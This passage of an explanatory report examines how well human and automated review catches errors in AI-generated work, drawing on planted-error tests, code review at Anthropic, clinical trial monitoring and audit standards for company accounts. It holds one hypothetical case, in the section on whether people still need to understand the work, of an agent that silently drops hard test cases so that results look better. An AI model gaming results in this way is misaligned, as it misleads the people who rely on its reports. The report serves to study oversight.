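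The hit rate covers only what appears on the X-ray screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A screener who does well on projected images can't stop a weapon that never goes through the machine. Planting errors in AI output has the same limit, because it tests only whether reviewers find the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

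A benefits agency could ask someone outside the review team to change an income figure in a copy of a real AI-drafted decision and put the copy into the normal queue. The agency's system would have to stop the copy from going out, even if a caseworker approved it. If the agency plants 60 errors this way and caseworkers find 36, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 72%.

To estimate the share of all errors that review stops, the agency has to multiply the catch rate by the share of outputs in the group where it measured that rate. Suppose 80% of its outputs have a recorded approval and 60% of those approvals followed a meaningful review, so the review share is 48%. Meaningful reviews catch 70% of errors and nominal ones catch none. If the agency planted errors at random among the outputs awaiting approval, it would measure a catch rate of 42%, because 40% of the errors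 would get only a nominal review. Multiplying 42% by the 80% of outputs with an approval correctly gives 34% of errors stopped. Multiplying it by the 48% review share gives 20%, which is too low because the 42% already accounts for the nominal reviews.

Planted errors also need to be about as hard to find as real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test automated reviewers. The first set was too easy to be useful for comparing AI models. Litvak made errors harder partly by deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best of 11 systems caught 71 of these harder errors and the worst caught 30. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested different systems on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best detection rate was 27%. An organisation that chose its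 own planted errors could therefore raise or lower its catch rate by making them easier or harder.

Assessors who plant errors to test reviewers need to check that the errors are really there. Otherwise, they would blame reviewers for missing errors that don't exist. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from clinical notes, 55 of 126 attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally.

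The test should also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. One automated rule that Fox and colleagues tried flagged 98.7% of error-free notes. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and Wolfe's volunteers missed a smaller share of targets when targets were more common. The measured catch rate will probably be too high unless planted errors are nearly as rare as real ones. At that rate, a small team may need a year to collect enough results.

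### The case for letting machines do the reading

If people miss half of the errors they are supposed to catch, an organisation might do better to improve its automated review than to count how often a person looked. Anthropic has published some evidence for this. It looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on its chatbot website, claude.ai, and found that about a third would never have reached users if Claude had reviewed every code change.

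Those bugs had already got past the company's engineers and any other checks it had at the time, so the one-third figure is an estimate of what automated review would have added for the most damaging bugs. The reviewer's catch rate for all bugs could be much higher if most are easier to spot. The finding also leaves out how many false alarms engineers would have had to work through.

After Anthropic introduced automated review, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Engineers mark less than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that is a weak measure of accuracy because they don't mark wrong comments that they ignore or follow without checking.

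*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the review process for Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. Before a change reaches anyone else, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change without having seen the first agent's work. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate security review can block the merge. A classifier then estimates the risk, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the software that installs updates and the files that control automated testing.

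The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo). Wang calls the question "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. From June to September, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

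This is good evidence that the team increased its output without a sharp drop in quality. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the review process, since the models writing the code may also have improved. And if merges doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes rose by 20%. Naito argues that where errors do severe harm, the absolute number of failures is what matters. For a coding tool, the extra output may justify a few more reverts because the team can quickly switch off a faulty feature, but a benefits agency can't undo an eviction so easily.

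Addy Osmani, a co-author of the team's account, argues more generally in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that a human need not read every line carefully. Two years earlier, Osmani had advised programmers to review every line of generated code. How quickly an industry can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check unread work in other ways and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Osmani declares an interest as someone who helps build a tool that writes code.

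Osmani's two costs are a sensible way to decide where people should spend their time. Under that approach, a person would still closely check code that takes card payments. Reviewing a small share of easily reversed changes and a large share of payment changes could both be good decisions.

### Whether people still need to understand the work

In 2013, Microsoft researchers classified 570 code review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. Reviewers also used comments to suggest better approaches, teach and share context. Osmani cites this study as a reason to doubt that machines can simply take over code review. A company that automates the search for defects still needs another way for engineers to learn how their system works.

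InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. As with any large program, it matters more whether somebody understands each part. On this team, an agent often fixes the problems reviewers raise, so the author may come back to a pull request that has already changed (Osmani, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, 2026). A reviewer's comment on such a change shows that the reviewer noticed a problem, but it isn't evidence that any person understood the fix.

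Bodkin and colleagues take the firmest position against this, writing that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". That goes too far as a claim about defects, because a well-tested change can work perfectly even if the person who approved it couldn't explain it. The argument is stronger for errors in the goal. Suppose an agent speeds up an AI experiment by silently dropping the hardest test cases. The code runs, the tests pass and the results improve. A reviewer can object only if they know what the experiment was meant to measure. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* leaves people to judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. They can't judge either from a list of passed checks.

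Naito objects that a probabilistic system that checks other systems must itself be verified, so a person who approves work based on an unverified AI check certifies something that nobody has reviewed. An organisation can address much of this objection by testing the checker. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case and drops any change to its automated reviewer that does not improve the score. However, past incidents cover only errors that came to light. Naito also limits the argument to fields where no mechanical check can establish that an output is correct, such as patent examination, which excludes a good deal of software.

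Software tests don't catch every error either. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, finds that AI-written tests often run and pass but detect faults less well than human-written tests. It also concludes that AI is better at flagging possible bugs than at confirming which ones are real.

### Do AI reviewers share the blind spots of AI authors?

In the Claude Code team's account, Claude is the main author and also every reviewer. The author and reviewers may therefore share a misunderstanding, just as an agent can write the same misunderstanding into both its code and its tests.

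The developer who blogs as paddo searched five weeks of personal logs and found 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had already reviewed it. The second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed in 45 of those reviews, and a serious one in 29, such as code that counted a refund twice after a connection timed out. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

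paddo calls these figures a signal, not a benchmark. One large pull request supplied 12 of the 29 serious finds, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also did not review the same changes a second time for comparison, and a fresh review by the same model might have found some of the bugs too.

Litvak ran the general-purpose models repeatedly on the same papers, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. But combining all 11 different systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best single system.

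But the systems' mistakes were far from independent. If they had been independent, the chance of all 11 systems missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, the product of their miss rates. All 11 missed the same seven errors out of 100. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In one case, the deleted text included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

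Fox and colleagues found that AI systems that check clinical notes also have trouble detecting omissions. They showed each system a sound note and a copy with one error, and recorded how often it scored the flawed copy lower. Across eight designs, the systems did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. A model from a second company did better overall but still had a large gap between the two kinds of error. Using a different AI reviewer may therefore help with many errors but do little for missing information.

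Changing the task helped more. Fox and colleagues had a system list the facts in a consultation transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. On artificial examples, one version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones, which is better than guessing but still misses most of the notes with omissions. On real notes from commercial products, the same version and threshold flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. Some of that 44.2% may have real omissions that the earlier checks missed. Even so, an error rate measured on artificial examples may not hold for an organisation's own work.

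False alarms matter because people usually have to sort them out. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested AI proofreading on 1,000 radiology reports. A simple version sent 192 reports to a person, and a version with three passes sent 88. Each found about 12 to 14 real errors, so roughly 85% of the reports sent by even the three-pass version were false alarms. A proofreader who sees that many may start dismissing flagged reports without reading them.

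### What to publish about automated review and catch rates

An AI reviewer's approval should never count as human approval. An organisation should publish how many outputs had only automated review, which models wrote the work, and which models reviewed it. Readers could then see whether a model had checked its own output.

The useful catch rate for people is the share they find of the errors that automated review missed. People and automated review need to be tested on the same planted errors, because they may find the same ones. Suppose automated review finds 60 of 100 errors and people working alone find 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 20 errors escape both. But if people find 45 of the 60 that automated review found and only 5 of the 40 it missed, 35 escape. People then catch 12.5% of the errors that automated review missed, even though they catch 50% of all the errors.

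The following invented results show what a company might report if it planted 150 errors over a quarter among 10,000 pull requests that all went through both kinds of review.

| | Wrong content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted | 120 | 30 |
| Automated review caught | 80 | 10 |
| People then caught | 30 of the remaining 40 | 6 of the remaining 20 |
| Escaped both | 10 (8%) | 14 (47%) |

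Overall, 24 of the 150 planted errors (16%) got through, including 14 of the 30 omissions (47%). Publishing only the overall rate would hide how often omissions were missed. With only 30 omissions planted, their true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 65%, so the company should publish the counts as well as the percentages. It should also say who designed the errors, and how many sound pull requests people and the automated reviewer each flagged by mistake.

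The report should also give the number and rate of reverts and incidents alongside these figures, because they come from real errors. However, they appear late and include only the failures that somebody noticed. If reviewers catch a smaller share of planted errors while reverts stay low, the company may be making fewer mistakes or may not have discovered them yet. It should look more closely at a sample of recent work before it cuts back on human review.

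## What did clinical trials learn from checking every record?

For decades, drug companies paid people to compare almost every figure in their clinical trials with the original hospital records. Regulators now encourage them to check less and to choose more carefully what they check. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this in experiments, and organisations using AI are only starting to face the same choice between checking everything and checking selectively.

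### How trial monitoring works

A clinical trial's sponsor, usually a drug company or a university, is responsible for the trial's quality. Doctors and nurses carry out the trial at sites, mostly hospitals and clinics. Suppose a nurse takes a participant's blood pressure and writes 142 in the hospital notes, which are the source record. Someone at the site then copies the figure into the case report form, which supplies the data the sponsor analyzes. The sponsor's monitors, who have no part in running the trial at that site, check the work in person or remotely.

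In source data verification, the monitor compares the form with the notes. If the form has 124 where the notes have 142, the monitor raises a query and the site corrects the entry. In source data review, the monitor reads the notes to judge whether the site kept adequate records and ran the trial properly. The monitor might find, for example, that the nurse took the reading after the participant's dose, although the protocol (the trial's written plan) required it before. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the two because a form can match the notes even if the participant should never have joined the trial.

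The difference is similar to that between confirming that someone ticked a box and checking that they did the task. Verification takes more work than recording an approval because the monitor has to compare two documents, but on its own it finds only entries that are missing or don't match.

### From full verification to risk-based monitoring

The main international rules for running trials are in E6, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry. The first version, from 1996, described a general need for site visits but did not require sponsors to verify every entry, though many did. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that verification makes up 25% to 40% of a trial's total cost.

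In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came out against routinely checking every record. *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014) quotes the agency's view that monitoring focused on the most critical data and processes was more likely to protect participants than routine visits to every site and 100% verification. European regulators took a similar position that year. In 2016 ICH issued a revision, E6(R2), which told sponsors to develop a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach", as quoted in *Monitoring in practice*.

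ICH's regulators endorsed the current version, E6(R3), in January 2025. It took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025 (European Medicines Agency, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, 2026). The FDA published its final guidance in September 2025, according to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026). A second annex, which covers trials that collect data remotely or draw on routine medical care, takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027.

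Practice changed more slowly than the guidance. Hamidi and colleagues cite a survey from before the COVID-19 pandemic in which only 20% of the industry had adopted reduced verification and 16% had adopted centralised monitoring. Both figures are probably higher now, because the pandemic kept monitors away from hospitals and E6(R3) has since come into force.

### How sponsors decide what to check

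Under E6(R3), a sponsor first identifies the trial's critical-to-quality factors, which are those likely to have a real effect on participants' rights and safety or the reliability of the results. In a trial of a stroke-prevention drug, these would include whether each participant agreed to take part and whether they had a stroke. The sponsor then considers what could go wrong with each factor, how likely that is, how easy it would be to detect and how much harm it would do.

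Where relevant, the sponsor also sets acceptable ranges in advance. Ranges for a whole trial are often called quality tolerance limits. Suppose the sponsor expects 4% of participants to miss their final brain scan and sets the limit at 10%. If 12% miss it, the sponsor has to investigate whether there is a problem with the trial as a whole, such as a scanning schedule that participants can't manage. The sponsor must then decide whether to act, since exceeding the limit doesn't automatically stop the trial.

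Sponsors can do much of the checking without visiting a site. In centralised monitoring, their statisticians and doctors analyse data from all sites as it comes in. If one site's blood pressure readings hardly vary, its staff may have copied or invented them. If another reports far fewer side effects than similar sites, its staff may not be recording them. The sponsor can then send monitors to those sites first.

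Monitors can also verify a sample, and increase it if they find problems. The *Study protocol* for one trial of a tuberculosis test at clinics in Mozambique and Tanzania gives exact rules for this. At each clinic, a monitor randomly picks three to five of the participants who joined since the last visit and checks all their key data. Whenever a participant's records raise more than five queries, the monitor picks additional participants to check.

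### How many errors full verification found

Sheetz and colleagues analysed 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. People or software corrected 3.7% of the data after sites had entered it. Monitors who compared the entries with hospital records prompted corrections to only about 1.1% of them.

A low correction rate is as ambiguous as a low intervention rate, because the monitors may have overlooked many errors. Sheetz and colleagues inferred the cause of many corrections from their timing, and could not tell critical entries from trivial ones. They worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring, and for Medidata, which sells software for running trials, so they had some interest in finding that verification adds little.

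The results gave more support to checking records for adverse events, which are side effects and other medical problems that arise during a trial. A sponsor can see from its own database that a scheduled blood test is missing, but not that a participant had a migraine that nobody entered. Sites recorded 7.5% of adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Sites would have entered some of these events anyway, but they probably entered others only because a monitor read the notes.

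Sheetz and colleagues also collected 1,376 major or critical findings from eight companies' internal audits. About 11% related to verification and 39% to source data review, so they favor moving monitors from the first task to the second. However, the companies had traditionally verified most of their data, so monitors may have removed many copying errors before the auditors arrived.

A UK cancer trial with 533 patients allows a more direct comparison, because its managers decided near the end to verify all the data. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared the data before and after verification. According to Sheetz and colleagues' summary, most of the errors were random copying mistakes. Correcting them changed one secondary analysis but none of the main conclusions. Full verification still missed four patients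 who should not have been in the trial.

Nobody knows how many errors verification typically misses. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles on its quality and found no absolute measure of its accuracy, only comparisons of one method with another. Sponsors could truthfully say that "all data were verified against the source" even if the data contained errors. Hamidi and colleagues point out that trials must keep calibration records for their measuring devices, but nobody has to test the people who do the checking. They conclude that sponsors should not cut verification before they know what share of errors it catches.

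### What happened when monitors checked less

A sponsor can also compare full and reduced checking directly, without knowing the catch rate of either. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) did this in the ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. They randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 non-commercial trials to either extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. At sites with extensive monitoring, monitors verified all the data for every participant. At sites with risk-adapted monitoring, they confirmed that every participant existed and had consented, but verified other key data for at least 20% or 50% of participants, depending on the risk. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as long on site.

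Independent auditors who did not know which type of monitoring each site had received then examined the files of 1,618 participants. They found at least one major violation for 64.2% of participants under extensive monitoring and 59.2% under risk-adapted monitoring. Adjusting for differences between trials and sites left almost no gap between the two groups. Given the statistical uncertainty, extensive monitoring could have lowered the rate by at most 8.2 percentage points.

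Monitors could not undo most of the violations. If a site gave a drug without the blood test that the protocol required, a monitor could report the omission but could not do the test afterwards. Sites also did not consistently improve with later participants, so the monitors' feedback doesn't seem to have prevented many violations. Brosteanu and colleagues attribute many of the violations to complicated or overly specific trial rules, which more checking would not simplify.

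ADAMON's auditors looked for major violations in areas such as consent and treatment, and would not have counted most of the small copying errors that full verification corrects. They counted a participant with one violation the same as a participant with six. Every site knew that auditors would come, which may have made staff more careful under both kinds of monitoring. The study also left out high-risk trials. Extensive monitoring did better on one safety measure. Of the serious adverse events that sites reported late or not at all, 18% were never reported under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under risk-adapted monitoring.

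The study also provides a rare estimate of the share of problems that monitors catch. Both monitors and auditors checked the consent process for 1,402 participants. The monitors found problems for 432 of them, and the auditors found problems for another 76. If those 508 were all the participants with a consent problem, the monitors caught 85%. The true rate is lower if both groups missed some, or if the monitors recorded minor problems that the auditors would have ignored.

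OPTIMON, a French study, made a similar comparison in 22 research studies. Klatte reports in a doctoral thesis that the researchers randomised 83 sites but could analyse only 759 participants at 68 of them. They measured the proportion of participants with no major problem left in consent, eligibility, serious adverse event reporting or the trial's main outcome. This measure leaves out mistakes in the treatment itself, which affected a quarter of the participants in ADAMON.

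Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021), a systematic review by Klatte and colleagues, combined the two studies. The risk of a major or critical finding was 1.03 times as high with risk-based monitoring as with extensive monitoring (95% interval 0.81 to 1.33). The best estimate is therefore almost no difference, but risk-based monitoring could still leave up to a third more participants with a serious problem. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate, and the certainty for most of its other comparisons as low or very low.

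One of those other comparisons came from START, an HIV treatment trial with 4,371 participants at 196 sites. All sites had central monitoring and checks by their own staff, and the researchers randomly chose some for annual visits by monitors as well. They recorded major or critical findings for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. The visits presumably uncovered problems that would otherwise have been missed, although none of the missed problems seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results. The visits cost about $2 million. If half the participants were at visited sites, that is roughly $36,000 for each additional participant with a finding.

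In ADAMON, every site received the same kind of independent audit, so a higher rate of findings was a bad sign. The START researchers looked harder at some sites than at others, and there a higher rate was a sign of better detection. An organisation that publishes how many errors its reviewers found in AI output would need to say how thoroughly they checked, or readers could mistake better reviewing for worse AI output.

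The MONITORING study, which Cochrane also reviewed, tested targeted verification on data from 126 participants in six trials. Monitors verified only key items such as consent, eligibility and the main outcome. About 1.5% of the data still contained errors when compared with a fully verified version. The study treated the fully verified version as correct, so it couldn't detect errors that both methods missed. Targeted verification also gave the data managers more work, which offset some of the savings.

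### Whether warning signs lead monitors to the right sites

Targeting saves effort only if sponsors can tell where the problems are. The TEMPER study (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018, *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*) tested the warning signs used in three large cancer trials. These included late forms, many unanswered data queries and unusually high or low rates of serious adverse events. Monitors visited 42 sites with several of these signs and 42 similar sites with few or none.

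They found at least one new major or critical problem at 88.1% of the sites with warnings and 81.0% of the others. The difference of 7.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Many of the problems were delays in getting participants to renew their consent after a minor update to the information about side effects. Without those, the figures were 85.7% and 59.5%, a difference of 26 points that is unlikely to be due to chance. This second analysis deserves some weight because a committee that did not know which sites had warnings recommended it before anyone saw the results.

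Counting the sites with at least one major problem can hardly distinguish bad sites from average ones when four in five ordinary sites have one. Monitors found critical problems, the most serious kind, at 36% of the sites with warnings and 19% of the others, but with so few sites this difference could also be due to chance. They also checked more consent forms at the sites with warnings, which gave them more opportunities to find problems.

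A trial's overall risk class may be an even weaker guide to where errors are. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 studies and found that the high-risk ones did not have more findings, even though monitors visited them more often. This is probably because researchers plan dangerous studies more carefully. The risk class shows where an error would do the most harm, which is still a good reason to check, but a sponsor needs other evidence to predict where errors will occur.

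### What sponsors report, and who sees it

Sponsors have to document a good deal about monitoring under E6(R3), but most of it stays between them and the regulators.

| Document | What it contains about checking | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | What monitors will check, how and why | The sponsor and its monitors |
| Monitoring report | What monitors reviewed, significant findings and follow-up | The sponsor's staff |
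| Audit report | What independent auditors found | The sponsor; regulators only in particular cases, such as suspected serious violations |
| Clinical trial report | The approach to quality, important problems, breaches of the acceptable ranges and what the sponsor did about them | Regulators |

Regulators do not routinely request audit reports, to protect the independence and value of the audits. A sponsor that expected its regulator to see every audit report might prefer auditors who found less. However, the sponsor must summarise important breaches of tolerance limits, and its remedies, in the clinical trial report. It must also decide which departures from the protocol count as important, using criteria specific to the trial.

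The public sees much less. *Lack of transparent reporting of trial monitoring approaches in randomised controlled trials* (Hsieh, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2023) examined 811 published trial protocols from early 2020 and found that only 48% contained any information about monitoring. Of those, 8% fully described what monitors would check, how often and who would do it, and 1% made the monitoring plan available. Even a complete protocol describes only what the sponsor intends to do. According to *Evaluating the evaluators*, the main published results typically also lack details of how well a trial was run.

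E6(R3) doesn't require publishing the percentage of data verified, but researchers sometimes do so in papers about verification. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports full verification for 444 of 456 patients, or 97%, which took 594 days of site visits. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (2025) reports that monitors verified 23% of the forms from a trial run during the pandemic and found errors in 0.36% of 340,532 entries. The second disclosure is more useful because it gives the result of the checking as well as its extent, though it doesn't show how many errors the monitors missed.

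### What carries over to AI output

The sampling results support re-examining a sample to estimate how much review was meaningful. In ADAMON, monitors found problems for 62.0% of the participants they checked under extensive monitoring and 64.1% under risk-adapted monitoring, although they checked less than half as many participants under the risk-adapted approach. Checking more participants uncovered more individual problems but hardly changed the estimate of how common they were.

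An organisation could also divide its checking as ADAMON's monitors did. They checked consent for every participant but most other data for only some. A benefits agency could have caseworkers compare the income figure in every AI-drafted refusal with the payslips, and examine the full file for a random sample. If the sample contained too many errors, the agency would enlarge it. The agency would need to publish figures for the two levels of checking separately, as it would for different risk tiers.

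Tolerance limits would reveal concentrated lapses that a review share can't show. Suppose a team merges 1,000 AI-written changes to payment code in a quarter and engineers meaningfully review 950 of them, for a review share of 95%. If 40 of the other 50 merged in a single week when both specialists were away, the average conceals a serious lapse. A company that had set a limit of five unreviewed payment changes a week would have to report the breach, explain it and say what it had done about the 40 changes. It should publish the limit in advance so that it can't later choose one it happened to meet.

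The biggest difference is that a trial has an original record. A monitor who finds a blood pressure of 124 on the form and 142 in the notes knows that something is wrong without being a medical expert. Reviewers can check some AI output the same way, such as figures copied from invoices, summaries of meetings or quotations from court judgments. A new payment routine or a forecast of demand for electric vans has no correct version on file, so the reviewer has to create something to compare it with, such as a test or an independent reproduction, which takes more time and skill.

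Centralised monitoring would also reveal less about AI-generated work. It works in trials partly because different people run each site, so a careless or dishonest site stands out from the rest. If ten teams use the same AI model and it makes the same mistake for all of them, none will look unusual.

The finding that copying errors rarely changed a trial's conclusions also doesn't justify checking decisions about individuals less. A trial measures an average over hundreds of people, so random errors in a few blood pressure readings largely cancel out. If an AI system wrongly refuses one family housing benefit and wrongly grants it to another, the agency's total spending may be correct, but the first family still doesn't have the money it needs for rent.

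## How do company accounts report on whether checks work?

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must tell investors every year whether the checks behind their accounts work. Congress created this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Companies do not have to publish what fraction of their invoices or estimates somebody reviewed. A company that reported on its review of AI output in the same way would say publicly whether the reviews work and describe any serious failures.

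### Who vouches for the checks

A control is a step a company takes to prevent errors in its accounts or find them in time, such as having a second employee approve every large payment. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report, stating that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. Under section 404(a), management assesses the controls over financial reporting once a year and publishes its conclusion. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls.

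Smaller companies and many recently listed ones do not need the auditor's opinion on controls. The Act also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). About 59% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2024 had to include an opinion on controls, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

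The executives' certificate is itself a recorded approval, and an executive could sign it without looking at a single control. Executives who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison, so they have a strong reason to ask questions before signing. In many companies, they ask the managers below them to sign similar statements, but this doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. Of the three, only the auditor's opinion requires someone from outside the company to test the controls.

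The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for these audits, sorts problems by how much damage they could do.

| Problem | What it means | Whom the auditor must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect a misstatement in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee the accounts to know about | The board's audit committee |
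| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the controls will let through a misstatement large enough to matter to investors | Management, the audit committee and the public |

One material weakness is enough for the auditor to give an adverse opinion, which means the company's controls are not effective. The accounts may still be correct. The severity of a deficiency depends on how likely a misstatement is to get through and how large it could be, whether or not one has happened. For example, if one employee can both add a new supplier and pay it, the company has a deficiency even if that employee has never stolen anything.

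### Why a signature is not enough

Many controls are automatic, like software that blocks a second payment of the same invoice. Others depend on a manager to decide whether a figure someone else prepared is reasonable. Accountants call these management review controls, and they are the nearest equivalent in company accounts to a person checking AI output. The reviewer did not do the work, has less time than the person who did, and often records only an approval.

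Auditors test both the design of a control and its operation. To test the design, they assess whether the control would work if a person with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. To test the operation, they check whether such a person does carry it out that way. AS 2201 ranks the methods of gathering evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking people is never enough on its own to conclude that a control works.

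In October 2013, PCAOB staff issued Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 because they had found so many poor audits of controls. It was their second report on the subject in 11 months, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In the section on management reviews, the staff warned that a sign-off, such as initials on a spreadsheet, provides little or no evidence by itself that the control is effective. Auditors should find out what the reviewer expected the figure to be, how large a difference would have led to a question, whether the data behind the figure were reliable, and what the reviewer did about anything unusual.

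### A review that fails the test

Suppose a wholesaler's customers owe it $50 million. Some will never pay, so the company has to estimate its losses and deduct them from profit. A report that sorts unpaid invoices by age shows $45 million as recent and $5 million as more than 90 days overdue. The company expects to lose 1% of the first group and 20% of the second, so an analyst using the report estimates losses of $1.45 million. The financial controller, who runs the accounting department, spends twenty minutes on the spreadsheet, sees that last quarter's estimate was $1.4 million, and signs off on the new one.

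The age report is wrong. When staff reissue an invoice, the software restarts its count of days overdue, so $10 million of the invoices listed as recent are more than 90 days overdue. The estimate should have been 1% of $35 million plus 20% of $15 million, or $3.35 million. The company has understated its losses by $1.9 million. If it reported a profit of $20 million before tax, the error is 9.5% of that profit, and auditors often start worrying at about 5%.

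An auditor who looked for the controller's signature would find it. An auditor who asked the four questions would find a control that could not have worked:

- The controller expected roughly the same figure as last quarter. That figure came from the same faulty report, so comparing the two could not expose the fault.
- The controller would have asked about a change of more than $2 million. The whole $1.9 million error could have appeared in a single quarter without prompting a question.
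- Nobody had tested whether the report dated invoices correctly.
- The file contains no query from the past two years. Perhaps nothing needed one, but the auditor cannot tell that from a controller who never looked.

The $2 million threshold is a design fault, because even a careful controller who followed it would have missed the error. If the company had set the threshold at $200,000 and the controller had skipped the comparison, the fault would have been in the operation. The two faults need different remedies, since training the controller would not fix a bad threshold.

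In a better review, the controller would first work out an expected loss from what customers have paid since the end of the quarter. The controller would also pick 25 of the "recent" invoices at random and compare them with the originals. Misdated invoices make up 22% of the "recent" invoices by value. If they make up the same share by number, the chance that none of the 25 would be misdated is about 1 in 500.

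All four questions would also apply if an AI system had produced the estimate. A reviewer makes the controller's mistake by comparing this month's AI forecast with last month's, or by checking an AI-drafted report against a summary that the same system wrote. The controller's review counts as "read" on the five-grade scale from "opened" to "independently reproduced", because the controller did not compare the estimate with anything outside it.

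The wholesaler's control would have been deficient even in a quarter when staff reissued no invoices and the estimate was right. The auditor judges the review, not the result, as with a re-examination sample of AI output. The main practical difference is volume. The controller performs this review four times a year, so an auditor can study each one closely, whereas an assessor has to sample when a team approves 400 pull requests a week.

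Other rules in AS 2201 would also suit assessors of AI review. Auditors should vary what they test and when, so that staff cannot prepare for the tests. They may use the work of a company's own staff, but not of staff who have little objectivity, however competent. A control can count as effective even if staff occasionally fail to carry it out, so the auditor has to judge how many lapses are too many.

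### How often auditors fall short

Auditors do not reliably ask the four questions either. PCAOB inspectors' list of common failures in 2024 included audit teams that did not evaluate the specific steps a manager took to judge whether projected revenue growth and costs were reasonable. Other teams accepted a control without considering that the person performing it had incomplete information.

Inspectors classify an audit as seriously deficient if the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates of such audits, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for individual firms.

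| Audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 81% | 76% | 58% |

These rates cover the audit of the accounts as well as the audit of controls. Inspectors mostly choose the audits they think are riskiest, so the rates do not show what share of all audits is deficient. The PCAOB also picks some audits at random. In 2024 it expected to classify 19% of the random picks as seriously deficient, against 37% of the risk-based ones. A year earlier the rates were 39% and 40%. Random picks made up only about a fifth of the audits inspected at the larger firms, so part of the fall in their rate could be chance. An organisation that wants to know how much of its AI review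 is meaningful likewise has to keep its random sample separate from any extra checks on work that looks suspicious.

A deficient audit does not mean that the accounts are wrong. Inspectors reviewed 312 audits at the six largest firms in 2025 and found 39 seriously deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 led to a company correcting its published accounts. This is reassuring about the accounts but is little evidence of how well they were audited, because an auditor who tested nothing would still be right to approve accounts that the company's accountants had prepared correctly.

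### Whether the improvement is real

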